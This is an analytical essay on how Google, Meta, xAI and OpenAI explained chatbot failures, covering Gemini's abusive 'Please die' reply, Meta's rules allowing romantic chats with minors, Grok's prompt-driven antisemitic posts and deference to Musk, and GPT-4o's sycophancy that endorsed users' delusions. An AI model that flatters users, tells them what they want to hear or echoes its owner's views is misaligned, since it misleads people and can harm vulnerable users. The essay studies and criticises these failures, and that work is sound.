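Raghavan didn't make clear in the post what "tuning" meant. The word often means further training, which changes a model's weights, but it can also mean adjusting the product, for instance by adding words to a user's request before it reaches the image model, which in this case was Imagen 2. Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app is separate from Google's "underlying AI models", which suggests a fault in the app. Yet he also wrote that "the model" grew more cautious over time. Weights don't change by themselves,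 so someone must have updated either the weights or something around the model. If the app was adding words, Imagen 2 may have followed its prompts accurately, and other products that used it would not have had the same fault. They might have had it if the weights were the cause.

Raghavan apologised and conceded that the feature "missed the mark", but he did not identify any earlier assurance that no longer held. He promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned, without saying what the earlier testing had missed. Google began to restore the generation of images of people in August 2024, using a newer model, Imagen 3. Because the model had changed, good pictures from it couldn't show where the fault in the old product had been.

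He also warned readers, "I can't promise that Gemini won't occasionally generate embarrassing, inaccurate or offensive results." The warning was candid and realistic, but "occasionally" is too vague to check.

### "Please die"

In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Gemini for homework about the challenges facing ageing adults. Gemini wrote that he was "a burden on society" and "a stain on the universe", and ended, "Please die. Please." Reddy said he had done nothing to provoke the message.

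Google told CBS News, in *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*, that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and that Gemini's reply was an example. It said the reply had violated its policies and that it had "taken action to prevent similar outputs from occurring". In a second statement, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'*, Google said the reply appeared to be "an isolated incident specific to this conversation". It was working to stop people from sharing or continuing that conversation while it investigated.

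In February, Google had explained which adjustment went wrong and why it had made it. Calling this message "non-sensical" gives no such explanation, and it is also a poor description. The message was grammatical, coherent and addressed to the reader, which made it more frightening than nonsense would have been.

The contrast may reflect what Google knew more than how open it wanted to be. The images resulted from a deliberate adjustment, so its engineers knew where to start looking for the cause. A single abusive reply in a long homework session might have come from a rare random choice, an odd feature of the pasted questions or a broader tendency in the weights, and Google was still investigating. The company had been able to name a cause earlier that year, when its search summaries recommended eating at least one small rock a day. It limited the use of satirical and humour sites in its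 health summaries, which makes sense if the model had repeated a joke from its sources.

Calling the reply "isolated" was a claim about frequency. Google could have tested it by restarting Reddy's conversation just before the final reply thousands of times and counting the abusive answers, then doing the same with other long homework sessions. A rate of one in 100,000 would suggest very bad luck, while one in 50 would mean that this conversation regularly produced abusive answers and that similar ones might too. Google published no such count with its statements.

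On 15 November, a user named Kol Tregaskes posted screenshots of another abusive exchange, in which someone had answered Gemini, "But I don't want to." According to PPC Land, Gemini drafted a reply that acknowledged this but added that "it would be best for everyone if you did". Gemini's previous message had the same wording as the one Reddy received, so Tregaskes had probably opened Reddy's publicly shared conversation and continued it. If so, the screenshots show only that Gemini could continue the abuse instead of retracting it when the first abusive message was already in its input, and they are not a second, independent case. A developer would still want to know about that tendency.

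### Meta's rules for chats with minors

Microsoft said Bing had missed the tone it was designed to have, and Google said Gemini had violated its policies. At Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the written rules themselves were at fault.

On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. The document set out which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. It allowed romantic or sensual conversations with a child, but not descriptions of sexual acts to a child in role-play. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages allowing romantic or sensual conversations after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies.

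A chatbot trained under these standards that flirts with a 14-year-old is doing what the document allows. If the document records what Meta intended, the flirting doesn't contradict a claim that the model behaves as intended. Testers who marked replies against the standards would have passed the flirting, however many tests they ran. The people who wrote and approved the rule made the mistake, and someone needed to read the rule and object.

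When a model breaks a good rule, the developer can keep the rule but has to find out why training or safeguards failed to enforce it. More tests help, because each violation counts as a failure. When a model follows a bad rule, the developer has to change the rule and then the model, since deleting a sentence from a document doesn't change the trained weights. The developer also has to reconsider the results of any test that used the bad rule as its standard.

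The two failures can occur together. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with test accounts registered to minors. Even Meta's permissive standards ruled out describing sexual acts to a child, so at least some of that behaviour probably broke the company's own rules. Correcting the passages on romance would not explain why the chatbots broke them. If Stone was right that Meta's general policies forbade what its detailed standards allowed, a chatbot could also follow the standards and violate the policies in the same reply. Whether testers counted that reply as a violation would depend on which text they used.

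Two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta said that it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or potentially inappropriate romantic subjects with teenagers. In the meantime, teenagers would have access to only a limited group of AI characters, which are chatbots with invented personalities. In January 2026, Meta announced that teenagers would lose access to all AI characters until it had finished a new version with parental controls. The ban covered users who had given a teenager's date of birth and those whom Meta suspected of being teenagers based on its age-prediction technology. Teenagers could still use Meta AI, the company's general assistant.

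Meta thus changed its rules, promised to retrain its models and restricted its product. It identified the faulty passages precisely, which few companies do. But withdrawing an internal rule is different from correcting a public statement about how the chatbots behave, and Meta announced the new training without giving rates of inappropriate replies before or after it. Meta may have added the January ban as a precaution while it built the parental controls, even though the training had worked, or it may have added the ban because the training left enough bad replies that it no longer wanted to rely on it.

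To distinguish between these possibilities, testers would need to run AI characters on an account that the product treats as a teenager's, with the ban and all filters turned off. They would also need to test Meta AI, which teenagers can still use, because restricting characters does not stop the assistant from giving romantic replies.

### Acting before the cause is known

A company can shorten its chatbot's conversations before it knows why the chatbot is abusive. Microsoft did this ten days after launching its Bing chatbot, limiting each chat to five turns. The limit could be expected to help whether long sessions made the model's responses worse or hostile users set the tone, as long as the trouble usually took more than five turns to develop. Google's pause on generating images of people was more certain to work because it stopped all such images, including inaccurate ones. With teenagers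 using Meta's AI characters, waiting for a full diagnosis before acting would have been hard to defend.

Changing the weights is slower and can introduce new faults. Developers need examples of the behaviour they want to remove and of nearby behaviour they want to keep. If Google's tuning of its image generator involved training, the case illustrates the danger of getting the second set wrong, because an attempt to correct one known weakness of image models produced another that embarrassed the company more. A turn limit also has side effects, but users notice them at once and the company can reverse them in an afternoon.

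Microsoft also limited the risk by loosening the caps gradually. If bad replies had increased at ten turns, the company could have returned to six, with fewer people exposed than if it had removed the limit in one step. But Microsoft was also changing the tags, the tone settings and other behaviour during the same weeks, so if there were few bad replies at 20 turns, it couldn't tell which change had worked.

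A restriction on one product or group of users doesn't protect anyone else. Bing's turn limit didn't apply to OpenAI's own customers, who got GPT-4 in March 2023. Whether they needed a similar limit depended on how much Microsoft's customised version of the model differed from theirs. At Meta, a 14-year-old who has given an adult's date of birth can still use the unchanged AI characters if the company's age prediction doesn't identify them as a minor.

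Restrictions can also prevent outsiders from finding the cause of an incident. After Microsoft limited Bing chats to five turns, outside researchers could no longer study the 15-question sessions that the company had blamed. They also couldn't ask the chatbot about itself. When Google disabled Reddy's conversation, it stopped strangers from prompting more abuse, but it also removed the only transcript outsiders could have used to restart the model. Once Microsoft's filters began to block the Copilot prompts, outsiders could tell from a refusal that a filter had worked, but not what the model would have written without it.

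The companies could have protected users and still preserved this evidence. An arrangement like OpenAI's permissive access for vetted researchers would have let a few outsiders rerun the blocked conversations while the restrictions stayed in place for everyone else.

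## Changed system prompts at xAI

xAI has repaired Grok mainly by editing its system prompt, and since May 2025 it has published much of that prompt. Outsiders can therefore examine its explanations more closely than they could examine Microsoft's or Google's. But the published files omitted the instructions that xAI blamed for its worst incident, and xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, gave different accounts of how far the model itself was at fault.

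### The instructions of February and May

In February 2025, Grok was naming Musk and President Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, but its answers then became milder. xAI admitted that a change to the system prompt had shielded the two men, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. In a since-deleted post, which Willison reproduced, xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin wrote that an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation.

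The Decoder reported that after xAI removed the instruction, Grok's replies to the same questions stayed softened or qualified, which suggests that the instruction was not the only cause. Grok also became more cautious about climate change and Trump's approach to democracy. In tests in April, it still did not repeat its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training. An unpublished instruction or a change in Grok's web search results could have had the same effect. Nobody outside xAI can tell which explanation is right without counts of the answers before and after. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to someone who called for more openness about such controls.

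On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player's performance. When users objected, Grok apologised and then returned to the subject. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt made early that morning and restored the previous version. It also promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, review prompt changes more strictly, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

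These measures control who can edit the prompt, but they don't show how much the model contributed to the incident. If the new line told Grok to mention South Africa in every reply, almost any model that follows instructions would have done so. If the line only covered questions about South Africa, Grok applied it far too widely, which would point to a fault in the weights. Outsiders can't tell which happened because xAI never published the altered prompt, as Kröger and Barkett (2025) note in *Don't Change My View*, a study of how to detect ideological steering.

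One version of the prompt circulated, but it came from Grok, and chatbots can make up their own instructions. That version told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives", which might explain why, on 15 May, it also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder noted that xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. By 21 May, Grok was citing mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

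### The antisemitic posts of July

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend, the company added instructions to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*. Some users soon complained about Grok's politics, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*.

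Late on 7 July, a separate update reached the @grok account, which answers people on X. For 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, called itself "MechaHitler" after a video-game character, and recommended Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate". Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into saying worse. But according to Maginative, one of the best-known exchanges began when a user asked Grok to identify a woman in a screenshot. Without being asked, Grok insinuated something about her surname, which it later described as often Jewish.

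On 8 July, xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line, and Grok's account stopped posting text. The company said it had also acted to block hate speech before Grok posts it.

xAI named a different cause on 12 July. The root cause was "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", according to a copy of the statement on a private website, *Groks instructies*. The update had reactivated old code that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. This code gave Grok further instructions, among them that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply "just like a human". xAI said these had led Grok to ignore its core values in some circumstances and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. It deleted the code, restructured the system and promised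 to publish the bot's new prompt.

Willison pointed out that the instructions xAI blamed were not in the prompts it had published. Those prompts did include the weekend's line about politically incorrect claims, which sounds similar and which a reader could have taken for the cause. A version of that line remained after the fix, with an added demand for "empirical evidence", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. No second incident on that scale followed, which suggests that the line alone was not enough to cause one. But the evidence is weak, because xAI changed other instructions and released a new model in the same week.

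### What the explanations imply about the weights

Within five days, xAI and Musk made four statements relevant to Grok's weights. The last is about a different behaviour, Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions.

| Date in July 2025 | Statement | Implication for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Musk: Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" | The weights, or the instructions around them, made Grok too easy to manipulate |
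| 12 | xAI: the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" | The update did not alter the weights |
| 12 | Musk: "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" | Training gave the weights faults that he could not correct with a prompt |
| 13 | xAI, on Grok 4: "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" | The weights contributed to the searches for Musk's opinions |

Musk's first explanation, quoted by PolitiFact, was that Grok was too compliant. That sounds like a trained disposition, but an instruction to match the tone of other people's posts could also produce it, so his remark is compatible with xAI's later account.

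xAI's statement of 12 July can mean two things. The narrow meaning is that the company changed some code and left the model alone. That is credible, since the posts began with the update and xAI said the update was active for the same 16 hours. The broader meaning is that the model's dispositions played no part, so that almost any model would have written the same posts under the same instructions. xAI published no rates that would support this, either for Grok with and without the blamed lines or for other models with them.

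Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted, called it credulous to blame a prompt update, arguing that a small change to the system prompt can't push other models into racism and Nazism. After 12 July, anyone could have tested this by giving other models the lines xAI had quoted from its instructions, but no such test appears to be public. Bicking may also have overestimated the other models. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he wasn't surprised by Grok's posts, because companies initially train large language models on unfiltered text from the internet. Other developers' models were trained on similar text, and they differ in how well later training stops them from reproducing it.

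In a post the same day, Musk attributed part of Grok's political behaviour to the model's weights. This seems to contradict xAI's statement, but he didn't clearly say that the weights made Grok praise Hitler. He wrote that he had spent "several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt" and blamed the foundation model, the general model on which a company builds its products. He expected the next one, V7, to be much better. The problem he described was how to avoid both "woke" answers and "mechahitler", and the next day he complained that the internet contains far more left-wing than right-wing "bullshit". Much of the "garbage" he had in mind may therefore have been left-wing text.

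Both statements could be true. The old code may have triggered the posts, and Grok's weights may have made it more susceptible than a rival model would have been. In that case, deleting the code would have stopped the posts but left Grok susceptible to the next careless instruction.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the posts stopped. Users soon noticed that it consulted Musk's views before answering some political questions. When Willison asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts on the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Others saw similar searches for abortion and immigration.

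Whether Grok 4 looked for Musk's opinion depended on the question. It didn't when asked about the best type of mango. When a user wrote "Who should one support" instead of "Who do you support", it gave a longer answer with a range of sources. In most of the tests run by the news agency AFP and published on SpaceDaily, Grok 4 didn't cite Musk. But when AFP asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, it looked at polls, then at Musk's posts, and wrote that one candidate's proposals could conflict with "Elon's vision".

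The published prompt did not tell Grok 4 to do any of this. For contentious topics, it asked for sources representing all parties. Willison thought the most likely explanation was that Grok "knows" that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. Hidden instructions were behind the July posts, so any argument from the published prompt needs caution, but in this case xAI confirmed that the model was involved. On 13 July, xAI added a note to the prompt that this behaviour was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and promised to fix the underlying model.

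Two days later, xAI explained the behaviour in a post that Willison (2025) quoted. xAI said that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model generated reasoning that as an AI it had no opinion. Because it could identify itself as xAI's Grok 4, it then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. This explanation specifies a trigger, a behaviour and a mechanism, though not how often the behaviour occurred, so it describes the disposition much better than "too eager to please" does.

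xAI's immediate response was to edit the prompt again. It added a line saying that Grok's responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The same update addressed a second problem. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 had searched the web, found a viral meme about the earlier antisemitic posts, and called itself MechaHitler. xAI told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching in such cases, and later added "even when asked" to the instruction about searching.

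Changing the prompt or the search tool is a sensible way to fix the surname problem, because the misleading pages would still be online after retraining. xAI had indicated that the prompt change for the searches about Musk was a stopgap. It did not report the promised fix in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which it last updated that August, or in the cards for two later models, Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. xAI may have trained the behaviour away without announcing it. Testers could check by removing the line about independent analysis from a later model's prompt and asking the model for its political opinions.

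### What outsiders can do with the prompts

xAI deserves credit for publishing its prompts. In May 2025, it and Anthropic were two of the only major AI companies that did so among those The Verge checked, according to a copy of its article, TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. GitHub records each edit, so Willison could find the exact sentences that xAI added on 15 July. Outsiders can also run an old prompt again and compare the results.

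The New York Times tested Grok with xAI's past system prompts, using 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Its reporters sent the questions through the API, the interface for software developers, each time with one of these prompts. They also ran a version without the prompts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the prompt of 16 May, but with the prompt of 6 July it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

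By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to the Times, quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The version without the prompts was much more neutral and resembled ChatGPT and Gemini.

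This is the best public evidence that xAI's prompts, more than Grok's weights, gave the chatbot its political slant on X. It is also consistent with Musk's frustration, since prompts meant to make Grok less "woke" did not move every answer in the direction he wanted. But the test measured slant on survey questions, which is very different from praise for Hitler. It also relied on historical prompts, and the published ones lacked the instructions that xAI blamed for the July posts. It also did not show how ChatGPT or Gemini would have answered with xAI's prompts.

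Kröger and Barkett tested something else: whether outsiders can detect a changed prompt from the answers alone. They used Grok 4 with its published prompt and with a version they had altered to favour a conservative Christian worldview. Their method, which they adapted from earlier work, has four steps:

1. Ask the same five questions several times under each prompt.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the lists for each prompt.
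3. Measure how similar the two averages are.
4. Shuffle the answers to each question between the two groups many times, and count how often the shuffled averages are at least as dissimilar as the real ones.

If that happens in fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles, the method reports a change. Kröger and Barkett made 50 comparisons, 37 with an altered prompt and 13 with an unchanged one, and the method classified all of them correctly. Thirteen unchanged comparisons are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because with a 5 per cent threshold there would be about an even chance of seeing none. A weekly check at that threshold would produce two or three false alarms a year. The method can also react to trivial edits, such as typing errors in the prompt. The experiment on Grok used only one altered version.

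Regular checks of this sort would have helped in the spring of 2025, when Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softened even though xAI said the prompt was unchanged. They could have shown whether the answers had shifted and roughly when, but not whether xAI had retrained the model or added an instruction elsewhere.

Two other tests compared Grok with rival models, though neither used xAI's prompts on the rivals. CNN asked several chatbots to adopt a white-nationalist tone and say whether people should be careful around Jews. Grok, like the others, identified that the request might elicit antisemitic tropes, but it complied, according to Mediaite's *CNN Correspondent Directs Grok AI to Adopt 'White Nationalist Tone' During Experiment*. This supports Musk's remark about compliance, but Grok's system prompt may have contributed to the result.

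Microsoft offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers. In its catalogue entry, *Grok 4*, Microsoft reports that it evaluated the model and found it "less aligned" than others it offers directly, with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak tests. Microsoft has little reason to exaggerate the faults of a model it sells access to. The finding makes it harder to believe that careless prompts were xAI's only problem, though it concerns Grok 4 and not the older model behind the July posts.

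The published prompts also cover only part of what xAI builds. Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, refused to show its prompt and responded to a user that it had instructions to refuse, according to Willison. Grok's website exposed the instructions for several of its personas, including one instructed to be a "crazy conspiracist", according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. xAI also retired the original Grok 4 from its API on 15 May 2026 and redirected requests to Grok 4.3, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*. If that is right, outsiders can no longer rerun the July 2025 prompts on the model that received them.

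### xAI's claims before and after release

xAI had published little that these incidents could contradict. *Grok Grok*, a review on the forum LessWrong of what was apparently Grok 3, noted that the release came with a blog post but no model card, xAI's usual term for a system card. Grok 4 came out without one too, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. At the launch, Musk and his team demonstrated the model for an hour without mentioning the antisemitic posts of the previous day, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025).

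Musk described Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", but that phrase doesn't specify what Grok will do, under what conditions or how often. The entry for all four incidents is therefore "no claim". xAI came closest to a revision on 13 July, when it conceded in a note that Grok 4 fell short of the ideal of a truth-seeking AI.

The Grok 4 model card is dated 20 August 2025, six weeks after the release. xAI describes instructions in the system prompt there as its "primary safeguard" against deception, political bias and similar tendencies. It reports that adding them sharply reduced deception and bias, but it doesn't give the rates without them. Its figures could therefore be accurate for the product but show little about how the model behaves without those instructions.

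To measure political bias, xAI asked Grok paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives. Another model scored the difference in tone between the two answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 (significant bias). Grok 4 averaged 0.36. This test could detect the kind of slant the Times found, but it might miss deference to Musk, which appeared mainly when users asked for Grok's own opinion. The card doesn't mention that deference or the July posts.

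The next cards show how two related tendencies, dishonesty and sycophancy, changed. The dishonesty rate comes from MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie. The sycophancy rate measures how much a user's wrong suggestion changes the model's answers. Lower rates are better for both.

| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
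| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | November 2025 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | November 2025 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | April 2026 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

For Grok 4.1, xAI turned from prompting to training. The company says in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that training the model to be honest and less sycophantic reduced dishonesty and sycophancy. But Grok 4.1 had higher rates of both than Grok 4. The two statements are compatible if the rates would have been even higher without that training.

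Days after that card appeared, users found that Grok ranked Musk above famous athletes and thinkers. Musk said people had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts. The card's sycophancy test measures agreement with the user, not praise for the company's owner, so its result could neither predict nor rule out this flattery.

xAI's clearest revised claim of 2025 had nothing to do with an incident. The Grok 4 card had reported that the model answered almost none of a set of harmful requests in six languages. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI disclosed that an error in the settings had restricted such tests to the English requests. It published multilingual rates for Grok 4.1, which answered 5 to 7 per cent of them, but it did not give a corrected figure for Grok 4.

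In January 2026, X limited Grok's image editing after users had used it to undress people in photographs. The limits changed what users could request but may not have changed what the image model would do without them. The language-model cards offer little evidence about this because they cover models such as Grok 4.20, which produces only text and calls a separate tool, Grok Imagine, to make pictures.

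xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) contains more about trained dispositions than the earlier cards. During training, a second model judged how serious Grok's undesirable behaviour was, and xAI reduced the reward accordingly. The company also ran an automated audit that put Grok into invented scenarios designed to bring out particular tendencies. Grok 4.20 endorsed users' delusions in 2 per cent of the relevant scenarios, down from 8 per cent for Grok 4.1. The card gives no figure for political bias.

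The audit also found that when the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 complied in 32 per cent of scenarios, compared with 16 per cent for Grok 4 and 20 per cent for Grok 4.1. xAI called this a side effect of better obedience to system prompts, and suggested that the same improvement might explain the lower dishonesty rate. This matters for a company that relies on prompts, because a Grok that more faithfully follows an instruction to be honest might also do so with an instruction like July's.

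xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, states in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) that the card's primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. The card also has sections on "epistemic bias", honesty and sycophancy. In August, xAI corrected several results in its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), including those for MASK and self-harm, five days after the card's original date. It listed the affected tests in a changelog, which it had not done when it corrected the multilingual results.

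## OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o and changes to training

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. Within days, OpenAI restored the weights of an earlier version, whereas xAI has mostly dealt with Grok's faults by editing its instructions. OpenAI also admitted that its review had missed the problem. However, the version it restored had apparently been too flattering as well.

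Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. According to VentureBeat (2025), one user reported that ChatGPT had praised a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick as genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. When another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, ChatGPT praised their clarity and self-trust.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback from users. It published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Willison (2025), writing under the same title, welcomed the longer post and recalled criticising the first as "relatively thin".

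### How GPT-4o learned to flatter

To update a model like GPT-4o, OpenAI starts with a base model that has learned to continue text. It trains this model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then applies reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe, popular with users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

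The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment and said each change had looked beneficial on its own.

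An invented example shows how changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. A user asks about a poor business plan, and the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 points above a flattering one. OpenAI has two new signals to add, each of which scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If it adds only one, with 20 per cent of the total weight, the candid answer still leads by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. If it adds both, with 20 per cent each, the candid answer's lead becomes 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.02, so the flattering answer scores higher. Engineers who tested each new signal separately would have seen the candid answer score higher in both tests.

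OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but neither post includes results from a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would have tested it. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

### How the update passed review

OpenAI tested the update with offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to a fixed set of inputs, and the results "generally looked good". Its safety evaluations mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the tests it required before launch tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

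Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the decision in more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Several candidate versions reached the A/B test, and one that employees came to call HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language.

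OpenAI released HH anyway, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing on Friday. It later wrote that relying on the positive signals from users "was the wrong call".

The A/B test was weak evidence because it shared a bias with the training. If people tend to reward flattery, training on their approval will teach a model to flatter, and a test based on their approval will favour that model. Of the checks that didn't depend on users' immediate reactions, only the expert review raised a concern. OpenAI acknowledged that even the experts had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, since some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

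A dedicated test for sycophancy might have helped, and Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, asked what such tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them. A test that checks whether a model gives in to a user on arithmetic could easily miss a model that tells a user to trust his delusions.

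### A new prompt, old weights and an admission

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began replacing the HH version of GPT-4o with an earlier one, a rollback that took about 24 hours. On 2 May, it said publicly that its review had missed the behaviour and explained why.

The prompt edit was a surface patch, and OpenAI expected little from it. According to VentureBeat, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said that system prompts are too blunt to steer nuanced behaviour such as disagreeing gracefully. The rollback removed HH's flattery but didn't train any model to flatter less.

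It isn't entirely clear which system prompt the restored version used. In its post of 2 May, OpenAI presented the prompt edit as a stopgap before the rollback, but it wrote in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it had also adjusted the system prompt "for the model that remained in production". Users may therefore have ended the week with old weights and a new prompt. If so, a drop in flattery compared with early April would not show that the old weights had been sound.

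The admission is closer to a revised claim than anything Microsoft, Google or xAI said after the incidents described above. OpenAI had published no rate of sycophancy for GPT-4o. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but as an aim rather than a description of the model's behavior. The statement closest to a claim came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who posted on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". OpenAI did not formally withdraw that statement, but its explanation contradicts the part about personality.

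OpenAI did withdraw its confidence in its tests, conceding that its offline evaluations "weren't broad or deep enough to catch sycophantic behavior". This concession applies to more than HH, because OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024 and had not run a dedicated launch test for sycophancy on any of them either.

### What the rollback restored

OpenAI described the restored model as an earlier version "with more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, a version released in late March. They report that GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had already said on X made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

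Rolling back to GG was a defensible choice in an emergency, because it had been in use for about a month without a backlash and OpenAI knew more about it than about any new model it could have trained in a weekend. But the lack of a backlash was weak evidence that GG was free of milder flattery. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, said people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". Users noticed HH's flattery within two days because it was absurd, but they could have enjoyed a subtler version for months.

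There were also warning signs before HH. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases do not establish that ChatGPT caused the crises. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe ChatGPT as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people throughout the spring and summer. HH was available for less than a week, so if they are right, most of the trouble in that period involved other versions.

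A rollback removes the newest change but doesn't show that the older version is good enough. OpenAI could have checked that by running its new sycophancy tests on HH, GG and the versions before them. In August, OpenAI acknowledged in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that in rare instances GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". HH had been gone for three months by then, so the admission appears to cover the model more generally.

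### Measuring the improvement

OpenAI published sycophancy scores three days later, when it released GPT-5. The card covers a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking.

| Model | Offline score (lower is better) | Sycophancy in live traffic, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent GPT-4o | 0.145 | baseline |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paid users |
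| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | no figure |

The card's text gives the first two scores in the wrong order, but its table shows that GPT-5 did better. The improvement from 0.145 to 0.052 is a 64 per cent fall, close to the preliminary figures from live traffic. That agreement makes it less likely that the offline result came from an odd choice of test conversations.

This time, OpenAI changed the training. It scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. This addressed the cause OpenAI had named in May, but if the tests used a similar scorer, their results may partly reflect GPT-5 having learned what the scorer misses.

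The figures also can't show what the rollback achieved, because OpenAI gives no score for HH and doesn't say whether "the most recent GPT-4o model" was GG or something newer.

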